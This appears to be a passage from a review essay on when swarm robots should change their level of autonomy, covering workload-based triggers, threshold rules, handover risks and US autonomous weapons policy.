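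Most of these experiments also gave flexibility little chance to help. Nearly all the missions with robots and drones lasted between 5 and 16 minutes, and the researchers usually changed the difficulty only between missions. Ashcraft's operators had the same map, good or bad, throughout each search, and Kolling's robots stayed on the map where they started. In such missions, a designer who knew the conditions beforehand could pick a suitable level of autonomy at the start and keep it.

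## Who should change the level of autonomy, and on what signal?

When a mission is unpredictable, a flexible swarm's performance depends on the decisions about when to change its level of autonomy. The operator, software, or both together can make those decisions.

### Operator, software or both

Supporters of operator control want the person to set the level of autonomy. Calhoun (2022) takes this side in *Adaptable (Not Adaptive) Automation* and describes adjustable automation as the forefront of human-automation teaming. Operators often know things that software cannot detect. In the earthquake search, the operator may have heard over the radio that a street is about to close, or may distrust the robots' cameras because of the dust. An operator who sets the level also knows what it is, at least at first.

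The drawback of letting operators change the level themselves is that they have an extra decision to make when they are busiest. Someone with forty unconfirmed pictures has to notice that they are falling behind, judge whether the swarm can cope and change the setting, all while more pictures arrive. *Characterization of Indicators for Adaptive Human-Swarm Teaming* warns that this can take time and may be unsafe if the operator is already overloaded. Some operators also lose time by placing many constraints on the automation, while others place few and risk it doing something they did not intend. In Kidwell's drone experiment, operators who changed the level themselves had a higher workload but noticed more changes.

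If software controls the level of autonomy, the operator does not have to decide when to change it. *Characterization of Indicators for Adaptive Human-Swarm Teaming* favours this approach and proposes a program between the human and the swarm that monitors both and raises or lowers the level. According to Hussein and Abbass, the main drawback is that the automation has the authority to delegate. The software may also change the level when the operator does not expect it, or for a reason the operator would have rejected.

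In one version of shared control, software steps in only when time is very short. Hussein and Abbass also describe a version in which the operator and the software are both active throughout and a negotiation algorithm determines the result. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* describes another arrangement in which the human and the computer each make suggestions and approve the other's.

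Any such arrangement needs a rule for disagreements. Suppose software proposes that the swarm confirm its own pictures because 18 are waiting. An operator who refuses probably has a reason, such as the dust. One who doesn't answer may be too busy to read the message, which is a sign that they need help. Under a sensible rule, the software would therefore accept a refusal but go ahead after, say, twenty seconds without an answer. The operator might still not know that the swarm had taken over. The right to refuse may also make little difference, since participants in the mixed-initiative swarm experiment followed almost every recommendation.

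### Asking pilots or overriding them

*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026) compared voluntary and forced handovers of tasks to automation in an experiment with 24 US Army aviators. The aviators did four cockpit-style tasks at once, including tracking a target and managing fuel. When the software calculated that their workload was too high, it either suggested that they hand over a task (voluntary) or took over the task itself (forced). In half of the sessions, the display also showed the automation's state and reasoning.

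Pilots understood the situation much better with voluntary handovers (p < 0.001). The extra decision did not significantly raise their workload overall (p = 0.205). Vogl and colleagues recommend a form of shared control in which handovers are voluntary by default and forced only in emergencies.

The conclusion that pilots trusted the automation more when they had a choice rests mostly on where they looked, because they spent less time watching tasks that they had handed over voluntarily. Trust questionnaires showed no significant difference. Watching an automated task less might reflect well-placed trust, but it might also be the start of complacency. The experiment had no condition with a fixed level, so it can help a designer choose between kinds of flexible autonomy, but not between flexible and fixed autonomy. It is also easier for a pilot to consider a suggestion about one of four tasks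 than for a swarm operator to judge whether a hundred robots are ready for more autonomy.

### The steps of an adaptive controller

An adaptive controller is software that changes the level of autonomy. It repeats the same cycle throughout a mission. In the earthquake search, the cycle could work as follows.

1. It measures something, such as how many pictures arrive each minute or how fast the operator's heart is beating.
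2. It uses the measurements to estimate a state, for example that the operator is busy 90% of the time.
3. It compares the estimate with its thresholds.
4. If the estimate has crossed one, it chooses a function to hand over, such as confirming pictures.
5. It tells the operator that the swarm now confirms its own pictures.
6. It checks whether the operator's workload has fallen and whether the team is still finding victims. If not, it reverses the change or tries another.

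Designers have used different methods to choose which task to automate. In the Army experiment, software used workload estimates for 192 combinations of tasks to choose the task whose removal should help most. *SAHRTA* (Heard, Fortune and Adams, 2020) describes a controller that automates every task the operator is not currently doing. This avoids interrupting the operator partway through a task, but it leaves them with that task even if it is causing the overload. Heard and colleagues plan to let later versions automate the current task too.

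The final check matters because handing over a function can have side effects. If the swarm takes over picture confirmation and starts to reject real victims, the operator's workload still falls as intended, so a controller that monitored only workload would classify the change as a success.

### One surge, two rules

The queue example used earlier can show why an adaptive controller needs more than one threshold. As before, requests take 15 seconds each and arrive twice a minute in a quiet phase and ten times a minute in a surge. The lower level of autonomy passes all of them to the operator, and the higher level one in four. At the end of each minute, software adds up the work that reached the operator, as a percentage of that minute, and applies this rule:

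- If the work is above 70%, raise the swarm's autonomy.
- If the work is below 15%, lower it.
- After any change, keep the new level for at least three minutes (the minimum dwell time).

The table compares this with a simpler rule that raises autonomy when the signal is above 70%, lowers it when the signal is below 70%, and has no minimum dwell time. The surge lasts from minute 3 to minute 8.

| Minute | Phase | One threshold | Two thresholds and a dwell time |
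|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Quiet | Lower level, 50% | Lower level, 50% |
| 3 | Surge | Lower level, 250% | Lower level, 250% |
| 4 | Surge | Higher level, 62.5% | Higher level, 62.5% |
| 5 | Surge | Lower level, 250% | Higher level, 62.5% |
| 6 | Surge | Higher level, 62.5% | Higher level, 62.5% |
| 7 | Surge | Lower level, 250% | Higher level, 62.5% |
| 8 | Surge | Higher level, 62.5% | Higher level, 62.5% |
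| 9 | Quiet | Lower level, 50% | Higher level, 12.5% |
| 10 | Quiet | Lower level, 50% | Lower level, 50% |

The level changes six times with one threshold and twice with two. With one threshold, raising autonomy cuts the operator's work to 62.5%, which is below the threshold, so the rule lowers autonomy again while the surge continues. By the end of the surge, 13 or 14 requests are waiting. With two thresholds, six requests pile up in the first minute of the surge, and the operator has cleared them by the end of minute 7.

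The thresholds must also be far enough apart that the swarm doesn't switch straight back. If autonomy rises when the operator's workload is just above 70%, and a quarter of requests still reach the operator afterward, the workload drops to about 17.5%. With a lower threshold of 20%, the swarm would immediately return to the lower level of autonomy. In general, the lower threshold must be less than r times the upper one, where r is the share of requests that still reach the operator after autonomy rises.

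The minimum dwell time has no effect in this example, but real requests arrive less regularly. If they arrive at random, about a third of quiet minutes will bring three or more requests, which is enough to push the work above 70%. The dwell time doesn't prevent these false alarms, but it stops the level from changing more than once every three minutes. Heard and colleagues cite a "yo-yo effect", in which frequent switching increases the operator's workload.

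A designer could instead require three readings in a row above 70%. Only about one in thirty sets of three quiet minutes would meet that condition by chance. But during a real surge, 18 requests would be waiting by the time autonomy rose. If the surge continued, the operator would need another twelve minutes at the higher level to clear them.

A long dwell time causes a similar delay if a surge begins just after autonomy has fallen. Raising autonomy late leaves a backlog, while lowering it late leaves the operator with little to do for a few minutes. It may therefore be best to apply the dwell time only before lowering autonomy. Hunt and colleagues also found signs of lingering workload after a swarm shrank, which is another reason not to hand work back at once.

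### The five classes of signal in MICAH

The rule in the worked example uses a single signal. *Characterization of Indicators for Adaptive Human-Swarm Teaming* proposes a framework, MICAH, that combines the five classes of indicators it is named after: mission, interaction, complexity, automation and human.

- Mission indicators show whether the team is succeeding. In a rescue, they include the percentage of victims found, the percentage of reported finds that are correct, and the time taken.
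- Interaction indicators show whether the operator's involvement helps, for example whether the team rescues more people when the operator does more.
- Complexity indicators show how demanding each task is, and so which one to take away from an overloaded operator.
- Automation indicators show how well the swarm copes by itself. Frequent collisions or a swarm that breaks apart would be bad signs.
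- Human indicators cover the operator's state, including workload, fatigue and attention.

The classes are useful together because each provides information that the others lack. Suppose the rescue rate falls. The automation indicators show that the swarm has broken apart, and the interaction indicators show that rescues rise whenever the operator steers it. That suggests lowering the swarm's autonomy, but the human indicators show that the operator is already close to overload. The complexity indicators show that confirming pictures takes most of the operator's effort. The controller could therefore give the swarm more autonomy over pictures and less over movement, so that the swarm confirms the pictures while the operator regroups the robots.

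Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) had already sorted triggers into five groups, based on the operator, the system, the environment, the task or mission, and time and place. MICAH gives more detail about what to measure and treats the interaction between human and swarm as a separate source of information.

Some of the indicators would be hard to use in a real search. Nobody can calculate the percentage of victims found without knowing how many are under the rubble. Interaction indicators are also easy to misread if operators step in mainly when the swarm is already doing badly.

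MICAH is a proposal based on a review of earlier work. According to the review, researchers had used the mission, complexity and human classes in adaptive systems, while the interaction and automation classes came from studies of swarms. Hussein and Abbass discussed the same five classes in 2018 and noted that it was not well understood how to combine them to select a level of autonomy.

### A simulated drone swarm with a live trigger

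One study used live measurements of operators in charge of a simulated drone swarm to change the help they received. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Rauffet, 2021) reports the experiment, which was part of Alexandre Kostenko's doctoral research. Operators looked for vehicles, read messages and assigned drones to zones on a map. Software used an objective indicator of mental workload to place each operator on a five-level scale.

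At level 4, the display flashed unread messages and zones without drones. Only level 5 gave the swarm more decisions. At that level, the software also marked the positions of possible targets from unread messages, sent drones to empty zones and did part of the vehicle inspection.

Rauffet compared 24 people who had this help with participants in an earlier experiment who did not. Those with help handled messages better, detected a larger percentage of vehicles and followed the prescribed procedures more closely, but they did not neutralise significantly more vehicles. They spent less time at level 4, but their time at level 5 did not differ significantly. Rauffet suggests that the help made people more effective without reducing their workload, because finding more targets gave them more to do.

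The comparison does not show what caused the improvement, because the two experiments took place separately and no participant had the same help all the time. Flashing unread messages throughout might have worked just as well, without measuring workload or changing the level of autonomy.

### Heart rate, speech and other body signals

SAHRTA, the controller that Heard and colleagues built, estimates workload from many of the same signals as the OFFSET algorithm and predicts the person's performance one minute ahead. It automates tasks if predicted performance falls below 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, or if the last three workload estimates all indicate overload. It hands tasks back if predicted performance rises above 0.85, or if the last three estimates all indicate underload. An overloaded person who is still performing well could meet the conditions for both automating tasks and handing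 them back, and the published rule doesn't specify which takes priority.

Eighteen people performed four cockpit-style tasks at separate screens, with workload changing every seven and a half minutes. Ten had no help from the controller. The other eight used two versions of the controller, each for half of the session. One version changed which tasks were automated, another changed only how the system communicated, for example by letting people answer radio messages by voice, and a third changed both.

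| Version | Low workload | Normal workload | High workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Automation changes | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Communication changes | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Both change | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.66 |

The table shows average performance. At high workload, every adaptive version performed better than no adaptation, and people's ratings during those phases were also lower (15.2 against 18.7 on a scale from 6 to 30). A NASA-TLX questionnaire at the end showed no difference.

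The scores cover only the tasks that people did themselves, so the versions that automated tasks are hard to compare with the others. The comparison between no adaptation and communication changes is fairer, because people had the same tasks in both. It also suggests that a system can relieve an operator without changing its level of autonomy. However, instead of recognising speech, the system assumed that anyone who spoke had named the right radio and frequency, which would have made the voice option look better than it was.

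SAHRTA did little to reduce underload. Average estimated workload in the quiet phases rose only from 9.8 to 10.6 on a 62-point scale, because tracking was the only task the controller could hand back. It could not generate radio messages or faults for people to deal with. A swarm controller would have the same difficulty in a quiet phase with few decisions to return.

### Brain signals

In 2014, Abbass and colleagues tested brain signals as a trigger for automation in air traffic control. They recorded the signals with electroencephalography (EEG), which measures electrical activity through sensors on the scalp. According to Hussein and Abbass's summary, participants perceived the task as less complex and their own performance as better when EEG alone triggered the automation than when task complexity did, either alone or with EEG. These perceptions do not establish that participants directed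 traffic better.

Adding information can make a trigger worse, depending largely on how the system combines its signals. Suppose two signals each detect 80% of overloads, each give a false alarm in 10% of normal moments, and make their errors independently. A system that requires both signals detects 64% of overloads, with false alarms in 1% of normal moments. A system that responds to either detects 96%, with false alarms in 19%. Either rule could be worse than using one signal, depending on whether missed overloads or needless switches do more harm.

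Another option is near-infrared sensing, which shines light into the head to estimate changes in blood oxygen near the surface of the brain. *Adaptive Human-Swarm Interaction based on Workload Measurement using Functional Near-Infrared Spectroscopy* (Abioye, Landowska and colleagues, 2024) proposes using it to adapt a swarm operator's display. The researchers tried the sensor on one person, a member of their own team, with two interfaces. The operator matched individual drones to tasks in the first, and in the second assigned clusters of drones, which then divided the work themselves.

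The recordings showed trends towards more activity in a brain region that scientists associate with workload and decision-making, but they did not establish which interface was harder. Abioye and colleagues acknowledge that the result is not generalisable, that movement and lighting can disturb the readings, and that the software has to be calibrated for each user. They have not yet connected the sensor to the display.

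Other researchers have used this kind of sensor to adapt a system in real time, though not with a swarm. In *Functional Near-Infrared Spectroscopy for Adaptive Human*, software learned to recognise each user's high and low workload from a calibration task, then adapted the interface as the user worked. Users performed better and were more aware than in a control condition. A short calibration might suit a swarm operator at a desk better than one whose normal readings have shifted after twenty hours awake in a disaster zone.

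### Where to set the threshold

Even with an accurate workload estimate, designers still have to choose the threshold at which automation turns on. Rusnock and Geiger (2013), in *The Impact Of Adaptive Automation Invoking Thresholds On Cognitive Workload*, studied this choice with a computer simulation of an operator. A higher threshold turns the automation on later, which leaves the operator more work. According to Hussein and Abbass, the extra workload sometimes came with better awareness and sometimes did not, depending on how demanding the task already was.

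If this is right, no single threshold will suit every swarm mission. An operator with a moderate number of pictures might learn something useful about the disaster from each one, while an operator who is already rushing would gain little from seeing more. But Rusnock and Geiger simulated both the operator's workload and awareness, so their results need testing with real people.

The table shows how far researchers have taken each trigger.

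| Work | Signal | Setting | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rauffet | Live workload indicator | Simulated drone swarm | Closed loop, 24 people |
| Heard and colleagues | Body signals, speech and predicted performance | Cockpit-style tasks | Closed loop, 8 people |
| Abbass and colleagues | EEG, task complexity or both | Air traffic control | Closed loop with people |
| *Functional Near-Infrared Spectroscopy for Adaptive Human* | Near-infrared brain sensing | Adaptive interface | Closed loop with people |
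| Vogl and colleagues | Workload calculated from the tasks | Cockpit-style tasks | Closed loop without body sensors, 24 pilots |
| Rusnock and Geiger | Workload thresholds | Simulated operator | Computer simulation only |
| Abioye and colleagues | Near-infrared brain sensing | Swarm simulator | Sensor tried on one person, loop only proposed |
| *Characterization of Indicators for Adaptive Human-Swarm Teaming* | Five classes of indicator | Swarms | Proposed |

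The simplest of these signals may be the most practical for a swarm. The Army team calculated workload from the tasks because it judged that turning noisy body signals into automation decisions was not yet technically feasible. Swarm software can easily count requests, as in the worked rule, but a count cannot show that an operator is exhausted or that one blurred picture needs two minutes of thought.

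In Johnson's meta-analysis, adaptive automation reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance. Trust was healthier when the operator's state or an event triggered a change in automation, and when the operator could see what had changed and quickly override it. Problems arose when performance triggered changes that were opaque or badly timed.

### Learning when to switch

Some of these systems already use machine learning. SAHRTA's neural networks learned to estimate workload and predict performance, although its designers chose the thresholds. *Real-time prediction of short-timescale fluctuations in cognitive workload* reports that software can learn to predict short swings in workload from recent events and the actions of people managing a simulated drone fleet. A controller with such predictions could raise autonomy before a backlog formed.

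A fully learned policy would choose the level of autonomy itself, with no thresholds set by hand. But Hussein and Abbass argue that machine learning, like hand-written rules, needs examples from many different situations, and that collecting them from people would take too much time and money. They recommend using computer models of the operator instead. Such models can mislead. In Ashcraft's experiment, the adaptive swarm beat the fixed ones with simulated operators but came last with real people.

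Recent swarm research has mostly been on other parts of the problem. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), people influenced a flocking swarm through one robot that acted like a sheepdog. Their workload was lower when they gave the robot task-level instructions than when they controlled its movements more directly, but the level of autonomy stayed fixed within each condition. The planning software that Chen and colleagues tested uses a simple event trigger. It returns work to the operator when a sequence of steps fails, which is a difficult moment to take over.

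*HECTOR* (2026), a paper on human supervision of robot fleets, still describes deciding when and how operators should intervene as a central bottleneck. It adds that no universal metric reliably predicts whether a plan will remain sound once the robots start to carry it out. A learning system would therefore have trouble telling good changes in autonomy from bad ones. If the rescue rate rises after a switch to more autonomy, the switch may have helped, or the swarm may just have reached a street with more victims.

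### When handovers go wrong

A controller acts on its workload estimate even when the estimate is wrong. A controller using the OFFSET algorithm, which never registered underload, might raise the swarm's autonomy during the first surge and never lower it. It might also mistake stress for physical effort and take work from an operator who was coping.

Confusion about who is in control can arise even when the estimate is correct. In research on automated driving, Lu classifies handovers by whether they are required, who starts them and who is in control afterwards. A swarm operator who misses a message may be wrong about all three. If the operator thinks the swarm is confirming pictures while the swarm waits for the operator, nobody confirms them. If instead the operator and the software both try to regroup a scattered swarm, the second order may arrive before the robots have settled after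 the first and scatter them further.

More explanation doesn't always solve this. In the Army experiment, displays that showed the automation's reasoning increased pilots' workload (p = 0.002). Vogl and colleagues also conclude that pilots understood and anticipated events better without these displays, although one of their tables lists better anticipation as a benefit of the displays. They recommend giving explanations selectively or on request.

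Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that greater transparency made people use automation more accurately, but letting people choose how much to see was no better than a fixed setting. Both findings can be true because the benefit of an explanation depends on whether the operator has time to read it. A swarm display could always show one short line saying who is confirming pictures, and give the reasons when the operator presses a button.

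Handovers are hardest when they return a task the operator has lost track of. Hussein and Abbass warn that automating a demanding, fast-changing task may relieve the operator at first, but the effort of regaining awareness later can cancel out the benefit. If the swarm also does the task badly, the operator may stop trusting it and refuse the next handover.

A rough calculation shows when a handover is worth the trouble. Suppose it frees a share s of the operator's time for T minutes, and the operator later needs R minutes to catch up. The handover saves time only if

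s × T > R

If letting the swarm allocate robots to streets frees half of the operator's time, and catching up afterwards takes three minutes, the swarm has to keep the job for more than six minutes to save the operator any time. The three-minute dwell time in the worked rule would be too short. The operator has to catch up because street allocation depends on where the robots have been and what they found there. Confirming pictures is a better task to hand over because each picture can be judged separately, so the operator can resume with almost no catching up.

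Before returning street allocation to the operator, the controller could also help the operator catch up by listing the streets the robots have searched since the operator last had the job. It could then ask whether the operator is ready, so that the handover is voluntary, as in the Army experiment.

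## When is a fixed level the better choice?

A fixed level of autonomy removes the risk of a failed handover between the operator and the swarm. The operator doesn't have to notice that the level has changed, catch up on a returned task or overrule software that has taken a task away. Swarm experiments haven't shown that flexible teams reliably do better, so sparing the operator this work may be enough to make a fixed level the better choice.

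### One division of labour

With a fixed level, the operator has only one arrangement to learn. If the operator in the earthquake search always confirms finds and the swarm always chooses routes, nobody has to check a display to see who should review a waiting picture. A fixed level also avoids the confusion that automatic switching can cause.

With a fixed level, the operator also gets all their practice at the level they will use. Suppose a flexible swarm operates at a middle level 95% of the time and at a high level 5% of the time, for surges. After 40 hours of missions, its operator has had 38 hours at the middle level and two at the high level, which is used when the work is hardest. Training can make up the difference, but a team with one level could use that time for something else.

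This advantage lasts only while the swarm can do its share. If dust covers the cameras, everyone still knows that spotting victims is the swarm's job, but the swarm now does it badly. An operator with no proper way to take the job back may improvise, for example by steering robots one at a time towards places where they suspect someone is trapped. The official division of labour then no longer matches the real one, which could easily mislead a colleague who takes over the shift.

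### No workload sensor

A fixed level doesn't depend on software that estimates how busy the operator is. In *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation*, Midwood (2026) proposes a cockpit that adapts to the pilot, but acknowledges that body signals vary markedly between people and that laboratory findings transfer poorly to real operations. Military pilots may avoid medical care because they fear losing permission to fly, so some would probably also resist a system that records signs of exhaustion.

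Even a fairly good sensor gives mostly false alarms if overload is rare. Suppose it detects 80% of overloaded moments and wrongly reports overload in 10% of normal ones. If 3% of moments are overloaded, about the share in the OFFSET exercise, then 1,000 moments produce 24 true alarms and 97 false ones. A controller that raised the swarm's autonomy at every alarm would be worthwhile only if the benefit of a correct switch were more than four times the harm of an unnecessary one.

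The argument weakens as overload becomes more common. If the operator is overloaded half the time, the same sensor gives 400 true alarms and 50 false ones. The argument also applies only to triggers that estimate the operator's state. Operators who change the level themselves don't need a sensor, and neither does software that counts unanswered requests.

Midwood's own example of a pilot who suddenly becomes incapacitated is a harder case for fixed autonomy. A system that waits for a lengthy confirmation would be of little use, so Midwood would allow some pre-authorised emergency actions if they are certified, limited in scope and clearly announced. Otherwise, Midwood prefers small, reversible changes, because an abrupt takeover could startle pilots and make them less willing to rely on the system afterwards. The article reports no new data, and Midwood presents the advantage of small steps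 as a prediction for others to test.

### Fewer combinations to test

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which covers armed systems but not unarmed ones like the earthquake robots. After a weapon's initial operational tests, the department's test director can require more tests for each new operating state. A change in how the weapon can switch between states may require new tests of the whole system.

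A new level of autonomy would probably count as a new operating state. A swarm with n levels has n(n − 1) possible switches between them, so there are none with one level and 12 with four. If routes, picture confirmation and retrieval can each be set to any of four levels, there are 64 combinations and 4,032 possible switches. Nobody could test all of these in rain, in smoke and with a failing radio. The directive also requires testers to look for unexpected emergent behaviour, a particular concern in swarms because much of their behaviour comes from interactions between robots.

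Designers can reduce the number of switches, however. A swarm with four levels has only six possible switches if it can move just one level at a time. A fixed swarm also changes state when it launches, regroups or loses radio contact, and those changes still need testing. If demand varies widely, a fixed swarm may be simple to test but overload its operator in every surge.

### Steady and short missions

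In the queue model, one level is enough if demand stays within the range the operator can handle. A fixed level also suits short missions. Complacency took about 20 minutes to appear in the flight simulator, so a five-minute mission may end before it develops. A short mission also leaves little time for the benefits of switching levels to outweigh the effort. The swarm experiment in which operators found the most targets under fixed manual control used five-minute trials.

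An operator who flies twelve such missions in a row still works for an hour and may become bored or careless. The team could change the level of autonomy between missions and keep it fixed within each one.

When a mission could turn out in several ways, the choice depends on how well the designer can predict it. Let q be the chance of picking the right fixed level beforehand, d the loss from picking the wrong one, and c the average loss that a flexible team suffers from late, mistaken or distracting switches. A fixed level is better if

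(1 − q) × d < c

Suppose the wrong level would mean ten fewer rescues per mission. If the designer picks correctly nine times in ten, fixing the level loses an average of one rescue per mission, so a flexible team does better only if its switches lose less than that. If the designer is right only six times in ten, fixing the level loses an average of four, and even a flexible team that switches poorly might do better. The formula assumes that one level is right for the whole mission. If the best level changes partway through, a fixed team loses something however well the designer predicts.

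### Fixing each function or phase

A designer can also set a separate fixed level for each function. In the earthquake search, the robots might always handle their own spacing and navigation, while the operator always decides when to begin a retrieval, because a mistaken retrieval occupies robots that other victims need.

Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, describe a similar division of work in Ukrainian combat. The drones navigate and divide tasks among themselves, and software helps determine which drone is best placed to continue the mission. The operator confirms the target and decides whether to attack. Fink and Westlake develop such systems, so they have an interest in their adoption. They write that software from one company, Swarmer, has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, but give no source for the figure. It also doesn't measure how many drones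 each operator supervised or how busy the operators were.

If a person must always make a certain decision, that person needs a working radio link to the drone. The designer must choose in advance whether the drone turns back, waits or continues towards a target the operator confirmed earlier if jamming cuts the link.

Another option is to set the level by phase of the flight. InternetUA's *Групове керування дронами* (2026) describes group control of drones by Ukrainian units, which has proved most effective for carrying supplies to the front. The operator marks a destination on a map, and software plans a route for each drone. The drones take off one after another, fly without GPS and avoid each other. The operator can see all the drones and switch between them, but only has to steer by hand in the final stage.

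These drones are closer to a team than to a swarm, since each has its own planned route. Their autonomy is also strictly flexible, because it falls during the mission. But the designer decides in advance when it will fall, so nobody has to choose the moment during the mission, and the operator knows that the handover is coming.

The operator's workload can still vary a lot. Suppose five drones each fly for 20 minutes and need manual steering for the last two. If they take off a minute apart, they reach the final stage faster than one person can steer them, and the fifth has to circle near the front line for four minutes. If they take off three minutes apart, none has to wait. The operator then steers for two minutes in every three, just within the usual 70% limit, and the last delivery arrives only four minutes later. Staggering the launches this way prevents the overload, but the operator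 still has nothing to steer for the first 18 minutes.

The Ukrainian account, from a regional recruitment office, reports that deliveries by drone doubled within a month in one of the first battalions to use group control regularly. The battalion may also have had more drones or better weather that month, and the account doesn't compare it with a unit that kept the old method. The office adds that group control reduces the load on operators, but gives no measurement.

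### What US policy requires of human judgment

The US directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define what is appropriate, and it doesn't require a person to approve each attack. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human input. Human judgment can therefore come earlier, when a commander decides where, when and against what to use the weapon. If the weapon cannot complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended, it must stop or request more input from the operator.

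A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only targets that an operator has selected. It can still find and track possible targets by itself, point them out, and choose when to fire. The directive distinguishes weapons by who selects the targets, so a designer could change how autonomously a weapon navigates without changing its category.

The approval process gives designers a reason to leave target selection permanently to humans. A weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A weapon with no autonomous mode is exempt from this review. Other exemptions include some supervised systems that defend bases or vehicles against incoming attacks. The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

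For every weapon, the interface must also be easy for trained operators to understand, for instance by showing which actions are theirs and which are the system's. This is simpler with a fixed level, because a flexible one requires the display to be correct after every switch.

These rules may be about to change. The department last updated the directive in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a new version within 90 days and a review every year. President Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, so the new version was due in early September. Anyone designing an armed swarm now would need to check whether it has replaced the 2023 text. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t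 Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions because people still disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon.

Congress may also turn part of the policy into law. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a Senate defence bill, not yet debated on the floor at the time, that would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgment. It would also write some of the directive's testing rules into law. Neither the bill nor the directive specifies what the human judgment would look like.

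People don't always follow written rules. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers a congressional watchdog's finding that, according to officials, the department's AI projects don't always closely follow its AI guidelines.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues for a stricter rule than the directive's. He led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, and thinks a person should always make the lethal decision in close ground combat, where a child by the roadside might be playing, hurt or planting a bomb. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in less cluttered environments, such as at high altitude or on the open ocean. His proposal would fix the level of autonomy by function and environment.

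Ramos's main example is his own mistake. Twenty hours into a firefight in 2009, he authorised an attack on the wrong location after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all appeared to confirm the enemy's position. Two Rangers were wounded. The case shows that a human can decide badly even with good information, and Ramos says that software that flagged contradictions might have helped. He still argues for human control, on the grounds that AI cannot judge intent in such places. One incident cannot test that claim, because nobody knows what an autonomous weapon would have done.

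Requiring a person to make every decision doesn't ensure that they have enough time to do so. If a swarm asks its operator to confirm ten targets a minute, the operator has at most six seconds for each. The designer could make the swarm hold fire until the operator has dealt with the queue. This would give the operator time to decide, but the swarm may miss some targets.

### Displays, group commands and extra operators

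Designers may be able to prevent overload without changing the level of autonomy. The Pentagon's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator programme is developing software to let one operator direct a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) repeats the department's announcement of 19 November, in which an official promises that the programme will cut operators' workload. The announcement gives no workload figures or details of how much the vehicles may decide, and the department had not yet published the results of its industry trials. Whether workload falls also depends on fleet size. If the software halves the work per vehicle but the operator directs three times as many vehicles, the total workload rises by half.

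In December 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior US Air Force acquisition officer, warned about a different source of overload, the amount of data reaching pilots who will direct Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones designed to accompany crewed fighters (Trevithick, 2026, *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*). Earlier proposals ranged from three to eight drones per fighter. Cropsey wants an interface as simple to use as a phone, however complicated the system behind it. He offered an official's judgment and no measurements, and the drones aren't due to enter service until around the end of the decade. Still, raising autonomy may not fix this problem, since a pilot who no longer steers the drones can still receive all their sensor data.

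A better display could shorten each decision. In the queue example, cutting the time per request from 15 seconds to six would reduce the operator's busy share from 50% to 20% in the quiet phase and from 250% to 100% in the surge. Both figures would fall in the same proportion, so the surge would still bring five times as much work as the quiet phase. Faster decisions therefore cannot keep the operator's workload within limits if demand varies too much for any fixed level.

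Extra operators have the same limitation. Four people sharing the requests equally would each be busy for 62.5% of the surge and 12.5% of the quiet phase, the same as one person whose swarm passed on one request in four. A second operator can shorten waits, though. If requests arrive at random, the average wait is about 35 seconds for one person who is busy 70% of the time, and about 14 seconds for two people who are each that busy and share a queue. But two operators also have to coordinate, and the two OFFSET commanders who shared a swarm disagreed about whether sharing it made their work easier. Dividing the work by task might be better. In the earthquake search, one person could fly the drone while the other supervised the swarm, which would remove the competing task that encourages complacency.

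Group-level commands are more promising because they can save more time in a surge than in a quiet phase. Suppose the operator spends 12 of the 15 seconds per picture working out where the robot is and what surrounds it, and the other three looking at the picture. If the display groups each minute's pictures from one building, the operator needs to spend those 12 seconds only once per group.

| Pictures per minute | One at a time | Grouped, all from one building |
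|---|---|---|
| 2 (quiet phase) | 50% | 30% |
| 10 (surge) | 250% | 70% |

One fixed level now keeps the operator between 20% and 70% busy. Grouping the pictures saves less time if they come from different places. With ten pictures from five buildings, the operator would have 90 seconds of work to do each minute. Some pictures would also wait up to a minute for the next group, and people may look less carefully at a grid of ten than at one picture at a time.

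Under the directive, an operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a particular formation of tanks as a single group, but not every tank of a certain model.

A display can also change the level of autonomy without anyone intending it. If software hides pictures it classifies as rubble, the operator has less to do, but the software now makes a decision that used to be the operator's. Moving those pictures to the end of the queue would leave the decision with the operator, provided there is time to reach them.
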